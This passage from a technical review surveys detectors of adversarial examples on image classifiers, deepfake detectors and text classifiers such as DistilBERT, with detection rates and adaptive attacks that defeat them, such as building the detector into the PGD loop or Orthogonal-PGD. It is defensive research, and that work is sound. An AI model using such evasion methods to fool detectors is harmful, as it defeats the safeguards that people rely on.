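Roth and colleagues checked whether noise affects attacked images more than natural ones simply because they lie closer to the decision boundary. If so, measuring that distance could replace the noise test. They moved in a straight line from each natural image to its PGD version and found that the true class and the wrong class tied, on average, 43% of the way along. At points along the line, they also ran DeepFool, with a binary search added so that it ended exactly on the boundary, and recorded the Euclidean length of the change needed to get there.

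Attacked images were somewhat farther from the nearest boundary than natural ones, with mean distances of 0.37 and 0.27, a ratio of 1.37. This agrees well with the position of the tie. If the tie comes 43% of the way from the natural image to the attacked one, the attacked image is $57/43 \approx 1.33$ times as far from it as the natural image is.

A detector that treats a short input-space distance as a sign of an attack would therefore tend to flag the natural images first. This result is specific to attacks like PGD that go past the boundary. DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the distance, though there is no obvious reason for them to be looser for one group than for the other.

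*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) builds a detector on the same observation. It counts the gradient steps needed to push an image across the boundary of a randomly chosen wrong class, and real images need very few. Ordinary attacked images were indistinguishable from real ones on this count. But when the attacker also made the image stable under Gaussian noise, the image moved away from the boundary and the count rose. An image that passes a noise test may therefore fail a distance test because its distance is suspiciously large. After 400 steps of such an attack, the counts for real and attacked images had almost no overlap, although that comparison covers only the 30th to 70th percentiles of each group.

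### Detection rates on ordinary attacks

Roth and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. Their default attack was PGD with 20 steps, at the smallest budget for which almost every attack succeeded. That budget was 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The detection rate hardly changed between 10 and 1,000 steps.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Accuracy under attack, no defence | Clean images flagged | Attacked images flagged |
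|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide ResNet | 2.6% | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7-layer CNN | 3.9% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4-layer CNN | 14.5% | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Inception V3 | 7.2% | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | ResNet-101 | 7.2% | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | VGG11 | 5.7% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
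| ImageNet, 2/255 | VGG16 | 6.1% | 0.3% | 99.9% |

The often-quoted detection rate of 99% at an FPR of about 1% therefore applies to the Wide ResNet and the ImageNet networks, but the rate is 94% to 95% for the two smaller CIFAR-10 networks. On the 7-layer network, the test also caught 96.1% of PGD attacks with a Euclidean budget, at an FPR of 1.0%, and 91.6% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, at an FPR of 4.8%.

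Kalita and Singh's noise-only score did far worse on PGD, probably because it used weak noise and was based only on labels and confidences. Both can barely change while a logit difference falls from 20 to 12.

Roth and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the standardised shifts of all the rival classes to correct the labels of flagged images. With it, the Wide ResNet classified 96.0% of clean images and 92.7% of attacked ones correctly. They compare this with an adversarially trained version of the same network, which classified 87.3% and 55.2% correctly. The comparison favours the noise test because the attacker in that case knew nothing of the defence, whereas PGD uses the network's weights, which contain the whole defence in adversarial training.

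### Attackers who know about the test

Roth and colleagues also tested an informed attacker, who averages over 100 noisy copies of the image at every PGD step. The test then caught 71.4% of the attacks on the Wide ResNet at an FPR of 4.5%, 75.5% on the 7-layer network at 2.8%, and 81.3% on the 4-layer network at 4.1%. The Wide ResNet, which had the best result on ordinary attacks, now had the worst. Its corrected accuracy on attacked images fell to 56.0%, about the same as the 55.2% from adversarial training, although its accuracy on clean images remained higher, at 91.7%.

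From these results they claim that even an attacker who knows about the defence "cannot evade our detector". That is a strong claim for a test that missed from a fifth to more than a quarter of such attacks. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) cut the detector's true positive rate (TPR) to 2.2% or less at an FPR of 5%, and concluded that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples.

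At those rates, the test flags attacked images less often than clean ones, so the claim about informed attackers fails, at least in the setting tested. That setting was a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 1,000 test images. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim that nobody can evade a detector, but it does not prove that every logit statistic fails on every network.

They do have some evidence for the wider conclusion. They replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network that takes as input the logits of the image and the average logits of its noisy copies, and trained it for 25 rounds, each time against fresh attacks on its latest version. The final detector still caught only 2.9% of new attacks at an FPR of 5%. These repeated failures suggest that the weakness lies in the signal rather than in Roth and colleagues' formula. But all of these detectors were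 tested on the same classifier, which had not been trained to resist attacks. Classifiers can differ greatly in how freely an attacker can change their logits within a given budget.

A theorem helps separate the general difficulty of detection from problems specific to logits. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector that withstands every attack within a budget $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack within $\varepsilon/2$. Given an image that may have been altered by up to $\varepsilon/2$, the classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier keeps its label. If not, the classifier searches everything within $\varepsilon/2$ for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. Such an image always exists, because the detector accepts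 the unaltered original, which is within $\varepsilon/2$. Any image the search finds is within $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ of the original, where the detector accepts only correctly labelled images. The search is far too slow for a deep network, so the theorem is mainly useful for checking whether a claim about a detector is believable.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. He subtracts the FPR, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%, then compares the result with the accuracy of the best known classifier under attack at half the budget. For the noise test, he gets at least 66% at 8/255, while the best classifier reaches 79% at 4/255. The noise test was one of only two detectors whose claims did not imply an enormous advance in classification. His figure matches the 7-layer network's results against informed attackers,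 since $100 - 2.8 - 24.5 - 6.2 = 66.5$. That claim was believable but turned out to be wrong. The same calculation for the Wide ResNet's headline result gives $100 - 0.2 - 0.9 - 3.8 = 95.1$, far above 79, so anyone who took its 99% detection rate to cover all attacks should have been suspicious from the start.

The converse of the theorem also holds, and it counts against the broadest reading of Hosseini and colleagues' conclusion. A classifier that withstands attacks within $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector for attacks within $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within $\varepsilon/2$. This detector uses only the classifier's outputs. It is also slow, and it rejects every clean image that lies too close to a boundary, so its accuracy on clean images falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack. Still, a network's outputs can reveal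 attacks if the network is robust enough and the detector checks the worst nearby change instead of a random one. Hosseini and colleagues' results support only the narrower conclusion that, on an ordinarily trained network, the logits of an image and its randomly perturbed copies offer no protection against an attacker who knows the defender is using them.

### What the test is still good for

Hosseini and colleagues confirm the original finding for attackers who don't know about the test. At an FPR of 1%, the test caught 96.6% of ordinary Carlini–Wagner attacks when the noise had a standard deviation of about 13 brightness steps out of 255, but only 38.2% when it was 1.3 steps. One would expect this difference if the shift depends on how the logits bend over some distance around the image.

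They also tried noise a hundred times stronger than the 13 steps. At that level, with pixel values clipped at black and white, hardly anything of the picture survives, yet the test still caught 96.9% of the attacks. This is probably because every noisy copy is close to pure static, so its logits are about the same whatever the image was. The shift is then a constant minus the original logit gap, and the test amounts to a threshold on the pairwise logit gaps that flags unusually large ones. These attacks used $\kappa = 50$, which is meant to produce a very large gap. Large gaps may also explain some of the success at moderate noise, because they have more room to shrink.

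Attackers without access to the network's weights are an intermediate case. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested attackers who had between 1% and 100% of the original training data. They queried the defended classifier, trained a substitute network on its answers, and attacked the substitute. On CIFAR-10, the share of attacked images that the system either flagged or classified correctly was on average 19.3 percentage points higher with the noise test than without it. Against the attacker with all the training data, the share rose from 25.9% to 57.8%. Part of the benefit may come from flagged queries giving the attacker no class label to train on.

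On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the average gain was only 2.3 points. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on Fashion-MNIST, which is hard to reconcile with an FPR near 1%. Mahmood and colleagues calibrated the thresholds for FPRs from 1% to 80%, and the size of the drop suggests that they ran the test at one of the higher rates. Where attacks are rare, losing 21 points on clean images far outweighs gaining 19 on attacked ones.

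Recent detectors build on the same premise. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) covers parts of the image instead of adding noise. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks for Radiological Imaging* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Its networks only decide between healthy and diseased, so each image has a single rival class and the method doesn't need a table of thresholds. The detector compares the output probability before and after adding noise, takes the median over eight noisy copies, and flags the image if the change exceeds two standard deviations of the changes on clean images.

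Averaged over three networks, three kinds of image and four attacks, this method detected 94.8% of attacked images at an FPR of 3.0%. The weakest combination of network and images averaged 89.0%, and the strongest 99.1%. However, the test conditions favoured the detector, because the attacks stopped as soon as the predicted class changed. This left every attacked image just across the boundary, where a little noise can tip it back. Pushing the image further past the boundary would also help an attacker because the detector uses probabilities instead of logits. If noise lowers the wrong class's logit lead from 1 to −1, its probability drops from 0.73 to 0.27, but if the lead falls from 20 to 12, the probability changes by less than 0.00001, which is too little to detect. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that an attack that survives noise is hard to construct and count this among the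 method's strengths, but they did not test such an attack.

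## How the logits change when words are removed or images are filtered

A detector can remove a word from a text or apply a smoothing filter to an image, then measure how far the logits move. The edit is meant to remove the attacker's change and spare the genuine content, whereas random noise disturbs an attack only by chance.

### Removing one word at a time

The usual attack on a text classifier replaces a few words with near-synonyms until the label changes. Those few words must then account for the wrong label. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, check every word for such an influence. They swap the word for a placeholder that means "unknown word", run the classifier again, and record the gap that remains between the originally predicted class $y^*$ and its strongest rival:

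$$\text{WDR}(x_i) = z_{y^*}(x \setminus x_i) - \max_{y \neq y^*} z_y(x \setminus x_i).$$

Here $x \setminus x_i$ is the text without its $i$-th word, and WDR stands for word-level differential reaction. The score is the ordinary logit gap if removing the word does not change the label, and it is negative if the label changes.

One of their examples is a film review that mentions "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". The classifier called it negative with a gap of 6.89, which fell to 3.43 when "worst" was removed. An attack replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", and the classifier then called the review positive with a gap of 4.02. Removing "tough" changed the gap to −3.64, and removing "silly" changed it to −2.75, so either removal returned the prediction to negative. Removing "absolutely", which the attack had not changed, reduced the gap from 4.02 to 0.79, whereas removing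 it from the original review had barely affected the gap.

Suppose an attacker changes "The acting was truly awful" to "The acting was truly dire", and the label flips from negative to positive.

| Word removed | Score, original review | Score, attacked review |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| The | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| acting | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| was | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| truly | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| awful / dire | 0.8 | −0.8 |

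The two scores in the last row must be exact opposites because the two reviews are identical without their final word. The classifier gives them the same logits, and only the class that counts as "predicted" differs. Removing the replaced word therefore reveals the attack only if the genuine review keeps its label without the original word. If that label had depended entirely on "awful", the last row could have read −0.5 and 0.5, and the genuine review would have looked like the attacked one.

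Mosca and colleagues train a classifier instead of setting a threshold by hand. They sort a text's scores, pad the list with zeros to a fixed length, and pass it to XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of small decision trees (here 29, each at most three levels deep). They trained it on 3,000 film reviews from IMDb, half of them attacked. Five other kinds of classifier did almost as well. The first three scores in the sorted list influenced the decision most, which fits attacks that replace two or three words.

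### Transfer to other attacks and datasets

The list of scores has the same form for any number of classes, so the trained detector can be used on another dataset or classifier without retraining. The table shows how the IMDb detector performed on DistilBERT, a compact language model, fine-tuned for each dataset. The only attack in its training data was PWWS, which chooses synonyms by their effect on the predicted probability. TextFooler replaces the most influential words first, IGA evolves its replacements with a genetic algorithm, and BAE uses a language model to find words that suit the context. The F1 score, given as a percentage, is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. FGWS, the older detector used for comparison, replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the confidence drops.

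| Dataset | Attack | WDR: F1 | WDR: attacks caught | FGWS: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | PWWS | 92.1 | 94.2% | 89.5 |
| IMDb | TextFooler | 94.2 | 97.3% | 86.0 |
| IMDb | IGA | 88.5 | 95.5% | 83.8 |
| IMDb | BAE | 88.0 | 96.3% | 65.6 |
| AG News | PWWS | 93.1 | 96.1% | 89.5 |
| AG News | BAE | 81.0 | 95.4% | 55.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 74.1 | 85.1% | 78.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 68.5 | 82.2% | 29.4 |

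Mosca and colleagues also trained a detector on news articles. Over all 28 tests of the two detectors, WDR led FGWS by an average of 9.0 points. Nearly three quarters of that lead came from the six tests with BAE, an attack whose replacement words need not be rare. On the other attacks, the average lead was 3.2 points.

The poor F1 on Rotten Tomatoes comes largely from false alarms. Its reviews are short, and Mosca and colleagues explain that a few genuine words in a short text may matter as much as an attacker's replacements. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, later found the same weakness in detectors trained separately for each dataset, so poor transfer between datasets isn't the only cause. On sets with equal numbers of attacked and genuine texts, WDR was right 92% to 94% of the time on AG News but only 56% to 77% on Rotten Tomatoes. Rusert also showed that an attacker can add words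 that trigger such detectors while the classifier's label stays correct.

False alarms are a problem even on long reviews. At its default threshold, the IMDb detector caught 95.2% of PWWS attacks and flagged 10.5% of genuine reviews. A more cautious threshold raised the detection rate to 98.4% and the false alarm rate to 17.7%. Mosca and colleagues recommend the cautious threshold particularly where attacks are rare and false alarms do little harm. But if 1% of reviews are attacked, about 8% of the reviews flagged at the default threshold would be attacks, and about 5% of those flagged at the cautious one.

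None of these attackers knew about the detector, and Mosca and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. They expect new attacks that spread their effect over more words. If two replaced words each add 3 to the wrong class's lead and bring it to 5, removing either one leaves a lead of 2, so neither word's score is negative. An attacker can build up a lead that survives the removal of any one word by continuing to replace words after the label has changed.

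### Which words to remove

WDR needs one run of the classifier per word, so later detectors try to remove fewer words. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2025) mask 20 words one at a time and measure the cosine distance between the text's average last-layer features before and after masking, instead of the change in logits. When they used gradients to choose the most influential words, the mean distance was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for genuine ones. The ratio of attacked to genuine distances was 1.93 with these words and 1.88 with random ones. As with the review in which "absolutely" mattered, attacked texts were sensitive to the removal of many words that the attacker hadn't changed.

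The choice of words still affected detection, because the detector also learns from the pattern of logit changes across the text. In one test on AG News, its accuracy was 88.7% with words chosen by gradient and 77.5% with random words. A detector trained on misspellings had an F1 of 0.943 on misspellings but 0.649 on an attack that substitutes words to suit the context. Training on the substitution attack and testing on misspellings gave an F1 of 0.862.

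*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model, trained to spot substituted words, to choose which words to mask, without measuring which ones matter to the classifier. It masks the five most suspicious words together and measures how much the classifier's confidence in the original label changes. In one case, the classifier labelled an attacked sports article as science and technology with 63% confidence, then as sports with 98% confidence after masking. Confidence alone is enough here because such attacks usually stop just past the boundary.

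RTD-Guard gives a good reason for masking the words that fit their context worst, rather than those with the largest gradients. In an attacked text, the words with the largest gradients tend to be the attacker's, but in a genuine text they carry the meaning, so masking more of them also damages genuine texts and causes false alarms. The words that fit worst in a genuine text are more often names and rare terms, which the classifier doesn't need. RTD-Guard had a slightly higher AUROC than WDR in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack (0.965 to 0.989 against 0.953 to 0.975). The difference in speed was larger, as RTD-Guard took 35 seconds to process 2,444 news articles and WDR took 384.

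Researchers disagree somewhat about what should replace a removed word. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, argue that text containing a placeholder may still be unlike normal text. They let a language model fill each blank with several likely words and count how often the label changes. When Zhu and colleagues compared masking, deleting and refilling the same suspicious words, the AUROCs on AG News differed by at most 0.013 for any one attack. How a detector removes words seems to matter little once it has found the right ones.

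### From covered patches to filtered images

The nearest equivalent to removing words from a text is covering an image one patch at a time. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* slides a dark square across the image and averages the entropy of the softmax output over all the square's positions. The average was higher for attacked CIFAR-10 images, and a detector based on it was more than 62% accurate in most tests and 96.5% accurate in the best. But PGD spreads its changes over the whole image, so covering a patch removes only a small part of them, whereas a filter can act on every pixel.

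Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, use a filter to protect deepfake detectors, which classify faces as real or fake. An attacker alters a fake face slightly so that the detector labels it real. The median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it, which removes isolated pixel changes but mostly preserves edges between large areas. They score each image by the absolute change in its logit for "fake", $|f(T(x)) - f(x)|$, where $T$ is the filter. In a network with a single sigmoid output, this logit is the log-odds of fake against real, so it serves as the logit gap.

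A short calculation shows what word removal and filtering have in common. Let $x$ be the genuine input, $x'$ its attacked version and $f$ the logit difference between the true class and the wrong one. If the edit $T$ removes the attacker's change completely, $T(x')$ equals $T(x)$, and the shift is

$$f(T(x')) - f(x') = \big[f(x) - f(x')\big] + \big[f(T(x)) - f(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is the attack's total effect on the logits, and the second is the harm the edit does to genuine content. Detection works when the attack's effect is large compared with the harm from the edit. In the five-word example, removing "dire" undoes an effect of 8 (from 5 for negative to 3 for positive), while removing "awful" reduces the genuine review's logit gap by 4.2. The shift is the difference, 3.8. An attack that goes far past the boundary makes the first bracket larger, so it can be easier to detect this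 way if the edit removes it.

The pilot with 100 images per category seemed to support this. The classifier was a *linear probe*, a single linear layer trained on CLIP's fixed features. After median filtering, its logit rose by an average of 31.06 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones.

Kim and colleagues at first missed this difference because they had converted probabilities back into logits using software that clips values very close to 0 or 1. The average shift on attacked images therefore came out as 0.30 instead of 31, less than the 0.85 on real images.

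### Six detectors and the effect of compression

The larger tests compared six deepfake detectors built on the same CLIP network but fine-tuned in different ways. LoRA, for example, trains about 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, while EFFORT uses a singular value decomposition of the weights to restrict what training can change. The attacked images came from four sources. One was the team's own set of generated faces, which they had attacked for a competition. The others were AI-generated images, face swaps and *reenactments*, in which a real face takes on another person's expressions. Each cell gives the AUROC on uncompressed images, then the AUROC after JPEG compression at quality 80.

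| Detector | Competition set | AI-generated | Face swaps | Reenactments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.91 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.58 |
| LoRA | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.51 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.76 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.69 |
| GenD-CLIP | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.62 |
| ForAda | 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.54 |
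| EFFORT | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.81 / 0.58 | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.89 / 0.72 |

Only EFFORT had a good signal on all four sources. The linear probe kept much of its advantage on the competition set but fell below 0.8 elsewhere. EFFORT's 0.98 is probably too favorable, because the competition attack targeted EFFORT and eleven other detectors, while the attacks in the other three sources targeted different networks. Kim and colleagues expect results against unfamiliar attackers to be closer to 0.81 to 0.89.

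They had predicted a stronger signal in detectors whose fine-tuning changes the original network less, but the results only partly matched. The linear probe, which leaves the network unchanged, beat full fine-tuning on the competition set, but LoRA was worse than either. EFFORT, which modifies the network heavily, was the best of all. Nobody has explained why, so a defender would need to test the signal on another classifier before relying on it there.

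Compression was a bigger problem for EFFORT, whose AUROC on face swaps fell from 0.85 at JPEG quality 95 to about 0.69 at 80 and 0.47, no better than guessing, at 70. JPEG removes fine detail much as the filter does, which leaves less for the filter to remove, and any part of the attack that survives compression may survive filtering too. This matters particularly for the competition images, because the team designed their attack to keep working after compression at quality 80.

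A larger filter recovered some of the signal. Kim and colleagues combined the logit shifts from four edits: median filters of two sizes, a Gaussian blur and a reduction in the number of brightness levels. At quality 80, this raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.88 on the competition set and from 0.68 to 0.74 on face swaps. The 5 × 5 filter replaced the 3 × 3 filter, which had the most weight on uncompressed images but almost none at this quality. No combination worked at quality 70 or below.

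Compression can also make genuine images look attacked. In an earlier experiment, the team cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the probabilities of eight detectors shifted. A classifier trained on these shifts separated attacked from unattacked images with an AUROC of 0.981. On the competition's test images, however, its false positive rate was 6.7% for images with an estimated JPEG quality of at least 90 and 87.2% for those below 50. Many photographs online have been compressed several times, so a threshold set on clean files could flag a large share of them.

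The team made their changes survive JPEG by putting a differentiable simulation of the compression inside the PGD loop, so that every step took its effect into account. An attacker who knows about the median filter could try to evade it in the same way, by including it in the loop and searching for a change that it leaves in place. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed around EFFORT might fool both the classifier and the check. Their competition attack targeted EFFORT but not the median filter, and they did not test one that targeted both.

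## Detectors that read inner layers or image statistics

Detectors that mask a word or filter an image still look for the effect in the classifier's output, which is what an attacker optimises. An attack can also leave traces in the earlier layers and in the image itself, and an attacker who only wants a wrong label has no reason to remove them.

Researchers have looked for signs of adversarial inputs in a network's features since at least 2017, when Feinman and colleagues used kernel density estimation to measure how densely the features of training images surround those of an input. In 2018, Ma and colleagues measured local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how quickly the number of neighbouring features grows with distance from the input. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts*, a 2025 preprint published in a journal in 2026, compares a network's layers with one another, unlike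 Kalita and Singh's Mahalanobis and feature-drift scores.

### Where in the network an attack takes effect

Let $z_k(x)$ be the output of layer $k$, with $D_k$ entries. An attack that turns $x$ into $x'$ changes each entry by an average squared amount of

$$d_k = \frac{\|z_k(x') - z_k(x)\|^2}{D_k},$$

and the change grows from one layer to the next by the factor

$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + c},$$

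where $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The detector's premise is that an attack makes $A_k$ very large at a few layers and leaves it near 1 elsewhere. If the average squared changes at five successive layers are 0.010, 0.012, 0.011, 0.50 and 0.55, for example, the growth factors are about 1.2, 0.9, 45 and 1.1, so nearly all of the growth happens in one step. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, start from a similar premise, that attacks affect layers unevenly.

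The team tested the premise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using four convolutional networks for each. For every step between layers, they measured the average growth caused by random crops, flips and noise, and set a bound three standard deviations above it. At least one growth factor exceeded its bound for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of the randomly altered clean images. On average, the largest factor accounted for 70% of the total growth in attacked images.

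The location of the largest factor varied. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it was most often in the final step, from features to logits. In the CIFAR-100 networks it was usually between two late blocks, and in two of the ImageNet networks it was in the first block. A detector therefore can't monitor just one fixed layer. It also can't compute $A_k$, because that requires the unattacked original, so the detector consists of two substitute tests that need only the input.

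### Recovering earlier layers from the last one

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a truck so that the network labels it a cat. The last-layer features now resemble those of a cat, but the features halfway through the network may still resemble those of a truck. On clean images, both sets of features resemble those of the same class. The *recovery test* (RT) uses small neural networks trained on clean images to reconstruct each earlier layer's features from the last layer's. For the altered truck, they would reconstruct the halfway features of a cat, and the reconstruction error would be large.

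The test computes the squared error $e_k$ for each of $n$ layers, then applies softmax to the errors to obtain a distribution $q$ over layers. Its score is

$$\text{RT}(x) = \big(\ln n - H(q)\big)\,\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k\Big),$$

where $H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$ is the entropy of the distribution. The first factor is zero when all layers have the same error and grows as the error concentrates in one layer. With four layers and errors of 2, 2, 2 and 2, the score is therefore 0. Errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average, but the score is 0.78.

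### The logit-layer test in full

No later layer exists from which to recover the logits, so the final step needs a separate check. The *logit-layer test* (LT) applies up to six image transformations and compares how much each one changes the prediction with how much it changes the inner features. For transformation $g$, which turns $x$ into $x^{(g)}$, the change in inner features is

$$\Delta z^{(g)} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_k \|z_k(x) - z_k(x^{(g)})\|^2,$$

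averaged over $m$ layers. The change in prediction is

$$\Delta \ell^{(g)} = \|o - p(x^{(g)})\|^2,$$

where $p$ is the softmax output and $o$ is a vector with a 1 for the class predicted on the original input and 0 for every other class. The score weights their ratio by the entropy of the original softmax output and averages the logarithm over the $G$ transformations:

$$\text{LT}(x) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \ln \frac{H(p(x))\;\Delta \ell^{(g)}}{\Delta z^{(g)}}.$$

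Logits of 6, 4 and 1 give a softmax output with an entropy of 0.40. Suppose a transformation changes the output to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and moves the inner features by 0.5. The change in prediction is $0.30^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.155$, and the score is $\ln(0.40 \times 0.155 / 0.5) \approx -2.1$. If the output instead changed to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05 and the features moved by the same amount, the change in prediction would be 0.915 and the score about −0.3. The paper proves that the change in prediction is at least ½ whenever the transformation flips the label.

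The team tuned the transformations on clean images to minimise the LT score, which favours transformations that change the inner features a lot but barely affect the prediction. An attacked image should be less stable, so its prediction should change more for the same change in inner features.

Despite its name, the test uses no logits, only probabilities, which saturate. According to the paper, the entropy weight is meant to emphasise inputs near the decision boundary, but PGD usually pushes an image far past the boundary, where the entropy is almost zero, so the image should have an unusually low LT score. This fits a separate measurement on the same 12 combinations of dataset and network, in which practically no PGD image had an LT score above the range of mildly altered clean images.

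Removing one part of the score at a time shows how much each part contributes to the AUROC. The average includes AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run together, as well as FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and Square, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs only the classifier's output scores.

| Part removed from LT | PGD | AutoAttack | Average over five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.986 | 0.996 | 0.981 |
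| Change in prediction | 0.947 | 0.964 | 0.939 |
| Entropy | 0.594 | 0.571 | 0.802 |
| Change in inner features | 0.655 | 0.500 | 0.813 |

The entropy matters at least as much as the inner features, and a detector can compute it from the softmax output alone. Detecting PGD and AutoAttack images well requires both signals. A plausible explanation is that a PGD image has very low entropy, like an easy clean image, but its inner features do not move the way an easy clean image's would.

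### Combining the two tests

The combined score, RLT, puts the two tests on a common scale by converting each score's percentile among clean images to the matching value of a standard normal distribution. It then squares the two values and adds them. An input at the 97.5th percentile on one test and at the median on the other scores $1.96^2 + 0 = 3.8$, and one at the 97.5th percentile on both scores 7.7. If the two tests were independent on clean images, a threshold of about 6 would give an FPR of 5%, so only the second input would raise an alarm.

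Because of the squares, an unusually low score counts as much as an unusually high one. RLT can therefore flag a PGD image whose top softmax probability is unusually high, much like a detector that rejects both very small and very large logit gaps.

The table gives AUROC for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. BEYOND is a competing detector that uses a separate, much larger network to compare an image with altered copies of itself. Except in the last row, the LID figures are for detectors fitted on attacks other than the one being tested.

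| Dataset and attack | LID | BEYOND | RT | LT | RLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.711 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.613 | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 0.556 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, Square | 0.662 | 0.993 | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.960 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.943 | 0.962 | 0.976 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 0.526 | 0.963 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
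| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 0.588 | 0.955 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.912 |

RLT matches or beats BEYOND on five of the seven. On the Carlini–Wagner attack, however, RLT does worse than either of its two tests alone. It is also weaker on a vision transformer, with an AUROC for PGD of 0.907 on CIFAR-10 and 0.845 on CIFAR-100.

RLT's results are weaker at a fixed threshold. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, it detected 99.3% of PGD attacks, 90.5% of Carlini–Wagner attacks, 88.9% of AutoAttack images and 84.8% of FGSM attacks. Raising the FPR to 50% increased the AutoAttack detection rate to only 93.9%. A detector with those rates has an AUROC of at most 0.96, so the perfect AutoAttack score in the table must come from a different set-up.

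The right threshold also depends on the condition of the clean images, as it did with JPEG compression. A threshold set for a 5% FPR flagged 5.2% of brightened images, 35.0% of noisy ones and 78.8% of pixelated ones. Setting a new threshold on images with the same alteration returned all of these rates to about 5%, but that requires knowing in advance how incoming images will be altered.

### Attackers who target the inner layers

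The team measured robustness as the share of attacked images that the system either flags or still classifies correctly. They used Orthogonal-PGD, an attack that separates the direction that fools the classifier from the one that evades the detector, so that pursuing one aim doesn't undo the other. At a false-positive rate of 5%, RLT's robustness was 75.4% with a per-pixel budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) and 33.7% with a budget of 8/255. BEYOND scored higher at the smaller budget (88.4%) but fell to 13.8% at the larger one. Four older detectors fell to zero.

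About two thirds of the informed attacks at 8/255 therefore succeeded against RLT. A simpler attack, which ran 50 steps of PGD on an objective combining the classifier's loss and the RLT score, reduced robustness further, to between 21% and 23% at the same FPR. RLT still did much better than the noise test, which caught almost nothing once Hosseini and colleagues attacked it, but these results don't support the preprint's description of RLT as "highly robust to adaptive adversarial attacks".

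Most of the resistance seems to come from the recovery test. The team took images that PGD had already pushed over the boundary and compared the direction that makes the misclassification worse with the direction that lowers each detector score. For RT, the two directions conflicted in 99.8% of images, with a median cosine of −0.76. For LT, the median cosine was 0.09, so an attacker can often make progress on both aims at once. When the single-objective attack targeted LT alone, robustness at an FPR of 50% was 46.5%, slightly worse than flagging half the images at random.

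At that FPR, RT alone had a robustness of 75.6%, compared with 68.5% for the combined score, so adding LT helped this attacker. Under Orthogonal-PGD, the combined score was more robust, at 80.8% compared with about 56% for RT alone. It isn't clear which would be more robust under a stronger attack.

Adversarially training the classifier raised robustness against the single-objective attack from about 22% to 93% at an FPR of 5%, partly because the classifier itself labels some attacked images correctly. In a separate test, an adversarially trained network classified 55.9% of attacked images correctly on its own, and adding RLT raised the share that was either correct or flagged to 83.1%.

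### Statistics of the image itself

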